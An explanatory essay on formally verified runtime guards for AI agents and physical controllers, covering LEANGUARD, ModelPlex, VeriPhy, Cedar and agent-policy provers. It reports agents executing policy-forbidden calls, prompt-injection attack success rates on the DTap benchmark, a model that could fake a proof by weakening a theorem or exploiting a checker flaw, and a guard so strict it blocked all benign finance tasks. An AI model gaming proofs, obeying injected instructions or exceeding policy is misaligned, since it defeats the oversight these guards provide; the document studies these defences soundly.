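The central theorem is that, for every rule and every history, the evaluator returns true exactly when the history satisfies the LeanLTL definition. Sankar and colleagues extend this to the whole admission formula, including how it handles errors, so any call that LEANGUARD allows satisfies the policy as LeanLTL defines it. Lean checks the proofs when engineers build the policy, so the guard does not have to prove anything at run time.

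A proof that covers every history is stronger evidence than the differential testing Amazon uses for Cedar, which covers only the histories tested. The proof does not rule out mistakes in the rules themselves. Its guarantee holds only if the adapter reports the facts correctly and every relevant call passes through the guard.

### Proofs written by a language model

Proofs like these take a lot of work, but language models can now do much of it, as they did for Keel. Using a language model to verify code that guards against language models may seem odd.

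A model can write the proof because Lean's kernel checks every step, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote it. If the model makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the proof and only time is lost. Schneider describes an earlier use of this idea, called proof-carrying code. The supplier of a program sends a proof with it, and the recipient checks the proof mechanically before running the program, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier.

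A model can still produce something that looks like a proof but isn't one. Lean's placeholder `sorry` can replace any missing proof, and a user can also add new axioms. LEANGUARD's build script lists the axioms that every exported theorem depends on and rejects any theorem that uses `sorry` or a nonstandard axiom.

A valid proof may prove the wrong theorem. If a model added the premise `limit < 0` to `stays_within_limit`, the theorem would be easy to prove but worthless, because `limit` is a whole number and can't be below zero. The model could also change the definition of `newTotal` so that it always returned 0. People therefore have to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but they can skip the proof. For the spending guard, this means reading four lines. Skipping the proof saves far more work for a larger guard.

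The same reasoning doesn't extend to rules drafted by a model. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to draft their rules from written policies, then reviewed and corrected the drafts by hand. They note that the proofs would not catch an error or omission in that step.

Trust in a proof also depends on the kernel being correct. One invalid rule was enough for the checker in BCF to accept a forged proof. A model that tries thousands of proofs until one passes could exploit such a flaw by accident, so it makes sense to confirm important proofs with a second, independently written checker.

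### LEANGUARD in customer service

Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Their policies for the three companies contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without a guard, with a guard that reported only that it had denied a call, and with a guard that also returned the broken rule and a hint.

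Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. The number may be higher because the researchers could not check afterwards whether customers had consented. About half of the 33 calls broke rules about the order of events, which a guard without memory could not enforce. With LEANGUARD, the agents executed no forbidden calls.

That zero is measured against LEANGUARD's own policy, so it confirms only that no forbidden call got round the guard in these runs. For a more independent measure, Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge whether the executed calls broke the benchmark's written policy. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without a guard, 5.6% with bare denials and 6.5% with feedback. Some of these flags were mistakes, such as those on roaming activations that the guard had allowed because its records placed the phone abroad. Others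 pointed to real omissions from the Lean rules, such as a limit on the total extra data a customer may buy.

The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with feedback. Only the drop with bare denials is statistically significant. With feedback, success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% in the shop but rose by about 2.5 points at each of the other two companies. In a further test of one model with four runs per task, success in the shop fell from 86.9% to 75.0%, so the drop there is probably real. One possible cause is a rule that lets an agent modify each order only once. The rule is stricter than the benchmark's policy and stopped 158 calls.

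Feedback made the agents less likely to repeat a denied call. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that an agent later carried out properly rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Many of the other denied actions were ones that no agent should have carried out.

LEANGUARD can also search for a repair, meaning a permitted alternative to a denied call. If an account has spent 60 of a budget of 100 and the agent proposes to spend 70, the search can suggest 40 and prove that the policy allows it. In a replay of the denied calls, 252 had failed because of their argument values, and the search found a proven repair for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original means of payment. The agents never received the repairs, so the test does not show how much the repairs would help. Proving that the policy permits a payment of 40 does not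 show that the customer wants to pay 40. People have to write a separate condition that specifies which changes preserve the customer's intention.

### LEANGUARD under attack

The second benchmark, DTap, tests prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an agent malicious instructions. A direct attack puts them in the request to the agent, and an indirect attack hides them in data the agent reads. LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. However, the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

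The agents failed 1,918 benign cases with the guard that they had solved without it, mainly because the researchers let them read the customer's records and public data but not change anything. In 992 of these cases, LEANGUARD refused to let the agent register a patient, and in another 810 it refused some other change, such as a booking, a trade or an email. Another 103 cases first failed because data were missing or because the guard could not work out what a call would do. In the remaining 13, the guard never intervened.

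The loss did not occur in telecom because its benign tasks rarely require the agent to change anything. The table gives the success rates in each field, excluding episodes that the benchmark could not score. There were more of these episodes with the guard than without it.

| Field | Benign tasks, no guard | Benign tasks, LEANGUARD | Direct attacks, no guard | Direct attacks, LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
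| Telecom | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Medical | 45.9% | 0.3% | 53.8% | 14.2% |
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% | 0.0% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% | 0.0% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| Files and operating system | 22.2% | 3.0% | not tested | not tested |

In the 289 direct and indirect attacks that still succeeded, LEANGUARD allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a wrong diagnosis or a false statement about a bill. Even a thoroughly verified guard on tool calls can't prevent this.

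### The guard that blocks everything

In finance, LEANGUARD blocked every direct attack, but it also blocked every benign task. Critics can fairly object that a proof of safety is worth little if a guard that blocks everything could also be proved safe.

Schneider recognised that a guard that enforces a stricter rule than the policy also enforces the policy, and that the strictest rule permits nothing. Ligatti and colleagues therefore require a monitor to be both sound, so that every run it lets through obeys the policy, and transparent, so that a run that already obeys the policy keeps its meaning. A guard that blocks everything is sound but not transparent.

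For the spending guard, transparency requires a second theorem, which states that the guard returns ALLOW if `spent + amount` is at most `limit`. This theorem is as easy to prove as the first, and the guard that blocks everything fails it. For shields, the proof of minimum interference serves the same purpose. LEANGUARD's central theorem holds in both directions, so an evaluator that denied every call would not satisfy it.

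These theorems answer the objection for the guard's code but not for its policy. The agents in the finance tests failed because LEANGUARD's rules allowed no trades, even though it may have applied those rules perfectly. A proof that a guard blocks only what its policy forbids doesn't show whether the policy forbids too much. Checking that requires comparing the policy with the work the agent is supposed to do.

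Granting more permissions would recover some of the lost tasks but also give attackers more opportunities. If an agent may pay suppliers up to 40 without asking, an injected instruction can make it pay 40 to the wrong supplier. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of successful attacks in fields such as finance overstates the protection that a more permissive policy would give. The customer-service tests let agents make changes but included no attackers, and the DTap tests included attackers but allowed no changes, so neither shows how well the guard can separate good changes from bad ones when the agent is under attack.

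## What can be proved when the guard protects a physical system?

A guard on a car must act earlier than the spending guard, which can wait until a payment would break the limit. By the time a check detects a collision, it is too late to brake. The guard may therefore allow an action only if a safe response, usually braking, will still be possible afterwards. Determining when that is true requires a model of how the car moves.

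### How much room a car needs

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. A learned component proposes an acceleration of at most A. The guard checks the proposal once in every control period of ε seconds, and its fallback is to brake, which reduces the speed by b every second. After allowing an acceleration, the guard can't intervene until the next check, so each check must allow for acceleration at A for the whole period.

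In that period the car covers up to εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of up to v + Aε. Stopping from a speed w takes w/b seconds at an average speed of w/2, and so a distance of w²/(2b). The car therefore needs

εv + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/(2b).

Multiplying out the square and collecting terms gives the guard's rule:

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

If v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, braking from the present speed takes 40 metres, and the control period adds 1.4 × 2.01, or about 2.8 metres. The guard may allow the acceleration if the obstacle is at least about 42.8 metres away. Otherwise, it must brake.

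The proof is an induction like the one for the spending guard. The invariant is d ≥ v²/(2b), which means the car can still stop in time. If the guard allows a proposal, the rule ensures that the invariant still holds at the end of the period. If the car brakes, each metre it travels reduces both d and v²/(2b) by one metre, so the invariant still holds. Since v²/(2b) is never negative, the distance d to the obstacle is never negative either.

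A guard that checks only whether the invariant holds now can allow a collision. With 42 metres left, the car can still stop, because it needs 40. If the guard lets it accelerate, 0.1 seconds later it has 39.99 metres left and needs 40.8. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it collides at nearly 3 m/s.

In the formula, safety also depends on how fast the guard runs. With a control period of half a second, the car needs 54.4 metres instead of 42.8. The safety proof therefore assumes a bound on the guard's running time, which was mainly a convenience for the payment agent.

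A robot needs more room to brake safely when obstacles can move. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves a control algorithm safe using the invariant that a moving robot's distance from an obstacle exceeds v²/(2b) + Vv/b, where V is the obstacle's top speed. The second term is how far the obstacle can travel while the robot brakes. The car above takes 4 seconds to brake, so an obstacle approaching at 10 m/s adds 40 metres. The theorem rules out collisions only while the robot is moving, so an obstacle can still run into it once it has stopped. The paper also covers a stronger property that requires the robot to leave the obstacle enough room to stop.

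### When the brakes are weaker than the model assumes

Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve 4 m/s² instead of 5. The obstacle is 42.8 metres away, so the guard allows the acceleration. At the next check the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s with 40.8 metres left, and the guard brakes. The car needs 51 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s, or more than 30 km/h.

The guard's code and the proof are both correct, but the proof has b as a premise, and that premise was false. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) makes the general point that a safety proof applies to the physical system only to the extent that the model is adequate.

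The engineer can choose a more cautious value of b. With b = 4 the guard requires 53 metres, and with b = 3 it requires 70. The guard then brakes much earlier than it has to on a dry road, so the learned component has less freedom. The proof holds for any value of b, so someone has to choose one from measurements of tyres, brakes and roads.

### ModelPlex: deriving the check from the proof

The braking rule is short enough to derive by hand, but most machines need longer rules, which are easier to get wrong. The method in *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the run-time check from a system model that engineers have already proved safe, and proves the check correct as it does so.

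The engineer models the system as a hybrid program, in which a controller's choices alternate with differential equations for the motion. The model allows the controller many choices, such as any acceleration that leaves enough room to brake. The engineer then uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that every run of this program is safe. The real controller can then be anything, including a learned component, as long as the model permits each of its choices.

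Mitsch and Platzer explain the method with a water tank of capacity m. The controller picks a flow f between −1 and 1 litre a second, where negative values drain the tank, and it chooses again after at most ε seconds. If the tank holds x litres now, it will hold x + ft litres after t seconds, so it can't overflow before the next decision if f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

This result is about an ideal tank, and a real one has leaks and sticking valves. ModelPlex therefore looks at each pair of successive measurements and checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the first to the second. Searching through the model's runs would be far too slow for a running controller. Instead, the theorem prover works in advance, rewriting the question step by step until only arithmetic is left. For the tank, with level x before and x⁺ after, the result is

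−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + ft, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

Every rewriting step is part of a proof that the final formula implies the original condition, so the check never accepts a transition that the model rules out. Mitsch and Platzer mention two mistakes that a person could easily make here. One is to require t = 0 at the end of the period because the program resets its clock with `t := 0`. The other is to check that the level is non-negative at the end but not at the beginning.

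The method produces checks for different moments in the control cycle:

- The controller monitor runs after the controller has chosen and before the valves move. It rejects any flow that the model forbids, so it is a guard in the usual sense.
- The model monitor runs when new measurements arrive and checks that the tank behaved as the equations predict.
- The prediction monitor looks one period ahead and checks that the chosen action stays safe even if the tank deviates from the equations by a stated amount.

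The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, so a prediction monitor is also needed. Suppose a tank holds 1 litre, contains 0.8, and the next decision is 2 seconds away. The ideal model allows an inflow of up to 0.1 litres a second. If the real inflow may exceed the command by 0.05 litres a second, the prediction monitor allows a commanded inflow of at most 0.05.

In a simulation, Mitsch and Platzer gave the tank a faulty controller and ran it every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller monitor rejected an unsafe inflow, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds the inflow was slightly larger than commanded. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command itself was acceptable, but the model monitor did at 14 seconds. The fallback kept the tank from overflowing because the disturbance was small.

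The paper also applies the method to earlier models of cruise control, speed limits, train control and a ground robot. KeYmaera X derived controller monitors automatically for the water tank and three of these models, taking under 25 seconds for each with the faster of two procedures. The largest monitor had 163 arithmetic and logical operations, which a processor can evaluate very quickly. Prediction monitors were less mature. The paper reports only one, for the water tank, and it took 31 manual proof steps in an older version of the prover.

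*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that ModelPlex, unlike Simplex, proves its switching conditions correct and monitors the physical model as well as the controller. A later paper, *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors do not reveal the full state.

Monitoring the model would not have saved the car on the wet road. While the car accelerates or cruises, its motion fits the model because braking force plays no part in it. The monitor can detect weak brakes only once the car brakes and slows by 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second instead of 0.5 m/s. It can raise an alarm then, but braking is the fallback, so there is nothing better to switch to. Only a bound on the deviation, set before the car drives, would help. Mitsch and Platzer state that no guarantee is possible if a real system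 may deviate from its model without limit.

### VeriPhy: from the model to machine code

ModelPlex ends with a formula over real numbers, and a processor has only machine numbers. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, describe a chain of tools that carries the safety proof from the model to an executable program for ARM or x64 processors. Their example is a small robot that must not hit the wall in front of it. Its model treats stopping as instantaneous, so the rule is simply that the robot may drive at up to its top speed V if d ≥ εV. (The car's formula reduces to this at top speed if A is zero and b is infinitely large.)

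VeriPhy first uses ModelPlex to generate what Bohrer and colleagues call a sandbox, a program that contains the monitors and the fallback and calls the untrusted controller. For the robot, the main condition on a proposed speed v⁺ is

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

The fallback sets the speed to 0, which always satisfies the condition. The check on the robot's surroundings is looser than the tank's equation. If the next measurement comes after t⁺ seconds, the remaining distance must be at least v(ε − t⁺), enough to keep driving for the rest of the period. Requiring the exact predicted distance would raise an alarm at every small sensor error.

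The next step replaces real numbers with intervals between two 32-bit integers. Each interval is guaranteed to contain the true value. A sum that is too large becomes infinity instead of wrapping round, which rules out the overflow that made the first spending guard fail. Comparing two intervals gives true or false, or unknown if they overlap. The sandbox uses the fallback unless the condition is definitely true. Finally, the verified compiler for the CakeML programming language turns the sandbox into machine code.

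The end-to-end theorem states that the robot is in a safe state as long as the program reports no violation of the physical model. The proof uses KeYmaera X, Isabelle and a third proof tool, HOL4. Its trusted computing base includes some definitions that the researchers translated by hand between tools, the solver for real arithmetic, and the sensor and motor drivers. The untrusted controller must be unable to write to the sandbox's memory, as Anderson's condition on tampering requires.

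The theorem also assumes that sensor readings are exact. The robot's laser sensor was off by up to 3 centimetres, so Bohrer and colleagues left a safety margin of about that size. They note that intervals could represent the uncertainty inside the proof, but the implementation does not do this.

The program was tested on a robot built around a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at 10 to 25 centimetres a second, with a control period of about a fifth of a second. One controller was correct. Another jumped to full speed near the obstacle, but the sandbox overruled it and stopped the robot about 2.6 centimetres short. The robot also stopped when an obstacle approached and followed one that moved away.

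These results are encouraging, but the test was an easy one because the robot moved at walking pace or less and could stop within 2.5 centimetres. In simulation, the researchers also tried large sensor errors and obstacles that drove at the robot. The monitor reported that the physical assumptions had failed, and the program left its control loop and switched to an unverified emergency routine. According to the paper's text, this routine kept the robot safe, but a caption describes the same kind of run as a collision caused by the environment. The theorem does not guarantee safety after the monitor reports such a failure.

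*Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the project's web page, lists two follow-ups. A 2019 paper applies the approach to ground robots that follow waypoints. Later work rebuilt the method on a logic of games between a controller and its environment, to make it more robust and to cover more kinds of model.

### When a neural network supplies the measurements

VeriPhy's robot measured its distance with a laser, but many cars rely on neural networks to interpret camera images, so a learned component may supply the facts that the guard checks. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, propose splitting the proof. Their example is a car that must stop within 3 seconds when a traffic light is red. One part shows that the car stops in time if the network reports red, and the other has to show that the network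 reports red when the light is red.

The first part is ordinary control engineering, but whether a car can meet the 3-second limit depends on its speed. The car in the braking example takes 4 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so it could meet the limit only at speeds up to 15 m/s.

For the second part, Păsăreanu and colleagues group similar training examples with the same label and use a solver to prove that the network gives this label to every input within some distance of the group's centre. A run-time guard triggers a fail-safe action whenever an input lies outside the proved regions. They had earlier tried this on a network that advises drones how to avoid collisions, and proved 177 regions safe, though for 52 of them the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers. That network has five inputs, while a colour camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million. If few real images fall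 in proved regions, the car will spend most of its time in fail-safe mode.

### A guarantee about averages

The proofs so far cover the worst case within stated bounds. Some systems cannot be guaranteed to reach their target in the worst case, such as a robot on a slippery hill that could in principle slip back at every step. To prove that such a robot still reaches its target with probability one, engineers can look for a supermartingale certificate, a function of the state whose expected value falls by a required amount at each step. It is the equivalent of a ranking function for systems that behave randomly.

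*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot climbing a hill towards a target 10 units away. Each step moves the robot 0.01 units forwards with probability 3/4 or 0.01 units backwards with probability 1/4. Its distance from the target therefore falls by an average of 0.005 units per step, which proves that it will get there. If part of the hill is steeper than the model assumes, the robot slips more often there and the proof no longer applies.

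One backward step doesn't reveal this, because the model allows for slips, so Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor bets against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each step. A slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4, so the bet is fair if the robot slips a quarter of the time. With a stake of 0.2, for instance, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.15 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.95. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20.

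Ville's inequality bounds the risk of a false alarm. In a game that is fair or unfavourable, a player who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the game lasts. So if the certificate is still valid, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. If the robot instead slips half the time, the wealth grows by about 4.5% a step and typically reaches 20 after about 70 steps.

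The 5% bound covers false alarms but not missed violations. In one test, weakening a controller's corrections by 5% broke the certificate's condition at every step, yet each of the three versions of the monitor detected this in at most 19 of 50 runs. When the corrections were weakened by 20%, every version detected it in all 50 runs, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. That would take two to four minutes for a car's guard that checks ten times a second.

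When a violation affects only some states, basing the stakes on earlier outcomes in nearby states helps. On a set of control problems, this version raised an alarm in 83.8% of runs, compared with less than 30% for the versions that ignored location. Giacobbe and colleagues also prove a bound on the time it takes to detect a persistent violation. The bound grows with the inverse square of the violation's size, so a violation half as large may need four times as many observations.

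A monitor like this is far too slow to trigger emergency braking, but it could alert a fleet owner that worn tyres or a new road surface have made the original proof out of date. The paper does not specify what the system should do after an alarm and lists shielding as future work.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems far more capable than a lane-keeping controller. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes a design with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier must produce a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative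 research, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to develop a "gatekeeper" of this kind.

The braking guard is a small gatekeeper. Its world model is the equation of motion, its specification is that d stays positive, and its verifier is the proof by induction. The dispute is over whether anyone can supply a world model for the harms that worry people most.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that formal proofs can't give strong guarantees about the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as well as the symbols describe it. For a threat such as an engineered pathogen, a model would have to predict what a molecule does inside a human body, and no model is close to precise enough. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the body's initial state that nobody can make. The wet-road example gives this argument some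 support, because a model with only a handful of parameters led to a serious crash when one of them was off by a fifth.

One reply is that a world model need not be precise if it represents its uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to include ranges of possibilities as well as probabilities, so that the proof covers all of them. An engineer who assumes only that b lies between 3 and 5 m/s² is already doing this, and must require a gap of 70 metres instead of 43. Greater uncertainty makes the guard more restrictive. If the possible effects of a new drug range from harmless to lethal, the gatekeeper will have to block it. A gatekeeper that blocks nearly everything is safe but unhelpful, like LEANGUARD's finance policy.

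Another approach is to monitor for signs that the physical model is wrong and switch to a fallback, as ModelPlex does. This works for the water tank because the next measurement will show a small excess of inflow while there is still time to drain the tank. It fails for the wet road because the evidence appears only once the emergency has begun. An accidental pathogen release would be worse, since its effects might take days to appear and there may be no fallback.

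Supporters also expect AI to greatly reduce the effort required. This is already happening for proofs, as Keel shows. But a proof checker can confirm every step of an argument about braking without establishing whether b is 5 or 4. Someone has to measure that by driving the car on a wet road. AI may help to design such experiments and build better models from the results, but the consequences of being wrong about an untested case remain.

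Dickson's argument therefore seems strong against a guarantee for AI systems that can act anywhere, but much weaker against gatekeepers for particular machines. In a railway or a warehouse, engineers can measure the quantities in the model, bound the errors and stop everything if a measurement looks wrong. VeriPhy has carried a proof from the equations down to machine code for one slow robot in a corridor. Extending this to a system with many moving parts and no obvious way to stop safely is mostly a modelling problem, which faster provers will not solve.

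## Can the rules be checked for gaps and conflicts?

A company's policy for an agent may contain hundreds of rules from several departments. LEANGUARD's central theorem shows that its evaluator applies any such list correctly, including one with bad rules. Engineers need a separate proof to show that a particular list has the effect its owner wants, and they have to redo that proof whenever someone changes a rule.

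A list of rules can have a gap, a case its writers didn't think of, which the rules then permit or block by accident. It can also have a conflict, where one rule cancels another that the owner was relying on. Both are hard to find by reading the list because they depend on how the rules combine.

### Asking a solver about two rules

Suppose the payment agent can view the company's accounts, pay bills from them and transfer money out of them to other accounts. The company wants to keep the agent from taking money out of its reserve account, and it writes two rules:

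- Permit: the agent may do anything with the company's accounts.
- Forbid: the agent may not pay bills from the reserve account.

A forbid overrides a permit. If a stands for the action and r for the account, the rules allow a request when

company(r) ∧ ¬(a = pay ∧ r = reserve).

The outcome the company fears is also a formula, r = reserve ∧ a ≠ view. To find out whether the rules allow it, an engineer joins the two formulas and gives the result to an SMT solver:

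company(r) ∧ ¬(a = pay ∧ r = reserve) ∧ r = reserve ∧ a ≠ view.

The solver looks for values of a and r that make the whole formula true. This formula is short enough to solve by hand. The account must be the reserve, so the action can't be "pay", and the last part excludes "view". That leaves a = transfer and r = reserve, which is the counterexample the solver returns. The agent can't pay a supplier from the reserve, but it can transfer the money to another account and pay from there.

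The company can repair the rules by forbidding every action on the reserve except viewing it. The formula then includes both r = reserve ∧ a ≠ view and its negation, so the solver reports that no values satisfy it. This proves that no request described by the formula can take money out of the reserve. If the company later gives the agent a tool for lending money, the new rule will cover that too, whereas a rule that forbade only "pay" and "transfer" would not.

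With three actions and a few accounts, a person could try every combination. Real requests also contain amounts, dates and names, which the solver handles as symbols. In August 2026 Google announced a verifier of this kind for CEL, a language it uses for access rules. Part of the reason was that AI agents now write some of these rules and may fit them too closely to the existing tests. Digital Magazin's *Google lässt den Z3-Theorembeweiser über KI-geschriebene Zugriffsregeln wachen* describes an example in which an engineer assumes that every request uses either a port up to 80 or one above 1024. The rule fails for every port from 81 to 1024, including 443, which encrypted web traffic uses.

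The same method answers other questions about a set of rules. In this table, x is a request, old(x) means that the old version of the rules allows x, and new(x) means that the new version allows it.

| Question | Formula for the solver | What a solution shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version permit anything that the old one did not? | new(x) ∧ ¬old(x) | A request that the change newly permits |
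| Do the two versions ever disagree? | new(x) ≠ old(x) | A request on which the decisions differ |
| Does a permit P ever have an effect, given the forbids F? | P(x) ∧ ¬F(x) | A request that P can let through |
| Do the rules allow anything at all? | new(x) | An allowed request |

For the permit question, finding no solution is the bad result. Suppose the treasurer adds a rule that lets the agent move money from the reserve to a savings account. The repaired forbid covers every such request, so the new permit never takes effect. The evaluator always resolves this conflict the same way, but the treasurer may not know the conflict exists.

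### What Cedar leaves out

If rules could contain arbitrary code, no procedure could always answer these questions correctly, for the reasons behind Rice's theorem. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon's access-rule language of the same name avoids this problem by leaving features out. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids some actions by some users on some resources, and may add conditions.

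Cedar has no general loops, and its policies can't change data or read anything beyond the request and the data supplied with it. They can compare, add and subtract whole numbers, but can multiply only by a constant. They can test whether a set contains an item, but can't apply a condition to every item in the set. To enforce a rule that no line of an invoice may exceed 20, for example, the adapter has to find the largest line and supply it as a single number. The solver analyzes the policy using that number and assumes the adapter calculated it correctly.

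Groups are harder to analyse. Cedar lets a team belong to another team, and a rule can test whether a user belongs to a team, directly or through other teams. The actual memberships aren't available to the solver, so it can assign its own. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a condition that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. No real company has such teams, but an unrestricted solver would assign these memberships and report a false counterexample.

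Adding a formula that says no team anywhere can contain itself would make the problem undecidable, because the formula covers all teams, and the solver could run out of time or give no answer. Any rule refers to only a finite number of users, teams and resources, so Cedar's translator states the conditions on membership for those alone. Cutler and colleagues prove that this is enough.

The resulting translation is sound, complete and decidable. When two policies are compared, soundness means that they never disagree if the formula has no solution, and completeness means that they disagree on some request that could really occur if it has one. Decidability means that some procedure always reaches an answer, though it may be slow. On the paper's example applications, translating and solving a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. In 2024 the soundness and completeness proofs were on paper,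 and the researchers were still working on Lean versions. The proofs cover only the formula, so an engineer also has to trust the solver.

One example compares two versions of the rules for a to-do list application. In the original, one policy let every user create lists and see the lists they owned, and another forbade interns from creating lists. A proposed replacement merged these into one policy that permitted both actions but excluded interns. The solver returned a request by an intern called aaron to see his own lists, which the old rules allowed and the new one blocked. Excluding interns only from creating lists fixed this.

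The mistake removed permissions, so an engineer who checked the new version only for extra permissions would have missed it. A security team may care most about extra permissions, but the interns would have noticed the missing ones first.

### When a forbid fails

Cutler and colleagues proved in Lean that a forbid always overrides a permit in any set of Cedar rules. They also proved that the evaluator denies a request if no permit evaluates to true, and that it can skip rules that don't concern a request without changing the decision. Rules that pass Cedar's validator can't cause certain errors, such as reading a field that doesn't exist. Writing these proofs about the Lean model exposed several bugs.

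The guarantee about forbids applies only when the forbid evaluates to true. If evaluating a policy causes an error, Cedar ignores that policy, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. LEANGUARD would deny the request. The difference matters if a company writes its spending limit as a forbid:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.spent + context.amount > 100 };
```

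Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, and a sum that doesn't fit causes an error that the validator doesn't rule out. For example, if 60 has already been spent, adding a proposed payment of 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, the largest number Cedar can represent, causes this error. Cedar then ignores the forbid policy containing the addition and allows the payment if a broad permit policy covers payments.

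A solver can find this problem because the translation represents errors as well as true and false. An engineer could assume that `spent` is never negative and use the solver to check whether the rules allow any payment above 100. The simplest repair is to make the limit a condition of the permit. An error then removes the permission, and the evaluator blocks the payment by default.

### NVIDIA's OpenShell policy prover

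Companies that sell tools for running agents have begun to include this kind of analysis. NVIDIA describes OpenShell as an open-source runtime that isolates agents in sandboxes and uses a policy file to limit their access to files, credentials and networks. A component called the supervisor acts as the guard by checking requests that leave the sandbox. According to NVIDIA, it can let an agent read from an online service while blocking writes to it.

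An agent that works for hours may need new permissions partway through a task, and a person reviewing every change may soon stop reading carefully. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, introduces formal methods for reasoning about such changes, including containment queries. A containment query checks whether everything a policy permits lies within some boundary, so it has the same form as the first formula in the table, with the boundary in place of the old version.

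Suppose an operator's boundary lets an agent read from a code-hosting site but not write to it. The agent asks for access to another program that also connects to the site. If the new policy would let that program upload files, a solver returns an upload as a counterexample, and the operator can reject the change. If there is no counterexample, the operator knows, without reading every rule, that the change stays within the boundary. An early version of OpenShell's prover, built on the solver Z3, searched for ways to send data out of the sandbox or get around a ban on writing.

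NVIDIA claims only that the prover can check whether "modeled permissions" stay within the operator's boundaries, including access that service providers add. This claim covers the policy, but not whether the supervisor applies it correctly or whether the kernel keeps the agent inside its sandbox.

### Policy controls in Amazon's AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses Cedar in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS announced a preview of the policy controls in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made them generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway intercepts each tool call and evaluates the Cedar policies before the tool runs. It blocks any call that no policy permits, but AWS notes that this covers only traffic that passes through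 the gateway.

Users can write policies in Cedar or describe them in English and have the service translate them. According to AWS, the service checks each draft against the tool's schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts. It then uses automated reasoning to look for policies that are too permissive, are too restrictive or contain conditions that can never hold. For instance, a rule for amounts both above 500 and below 100 can never permit anything.

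Checks for rules that permit everything, permit nothing or can never apply are easy to automate because the owner doesn't have to state what the rules are for. For the same reason, they find only extreme faults. The two original rules for the reserve account would pass these checks, since they allow some requests and block others. Finding the transfer that emptied the reserve required a formula for the outcome the company wanted to prevent, which only the company could supply.

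### What AWS claims for Greenlight

AWS announced Greenlight, a broader service for governing agents, at its 2026 re:Invent conference and released it as a preview. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* reports that a language model drafts rules from a company's documents and records. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and finds ways an agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Greenlight deploys the approved rules to AgentCore's gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox, where the agent can't change them.

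Before accepting a rule change, a team can also check which recorded tool calls it would block. This would expose rules as restrictive as LEANGUARD's finance policy. But recordings include only what past agents tried to do, so a new rule may still block work that no agent has attempted yet.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, made a stronger claim in his keynote. As ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports, he said that Greenlight applies proof to agents so that they never break their specified rules. He argued that an agent with a 0.1% error rate has only about a 35% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a mistake. (The figure is closer to 37%, if the errors are independent.)

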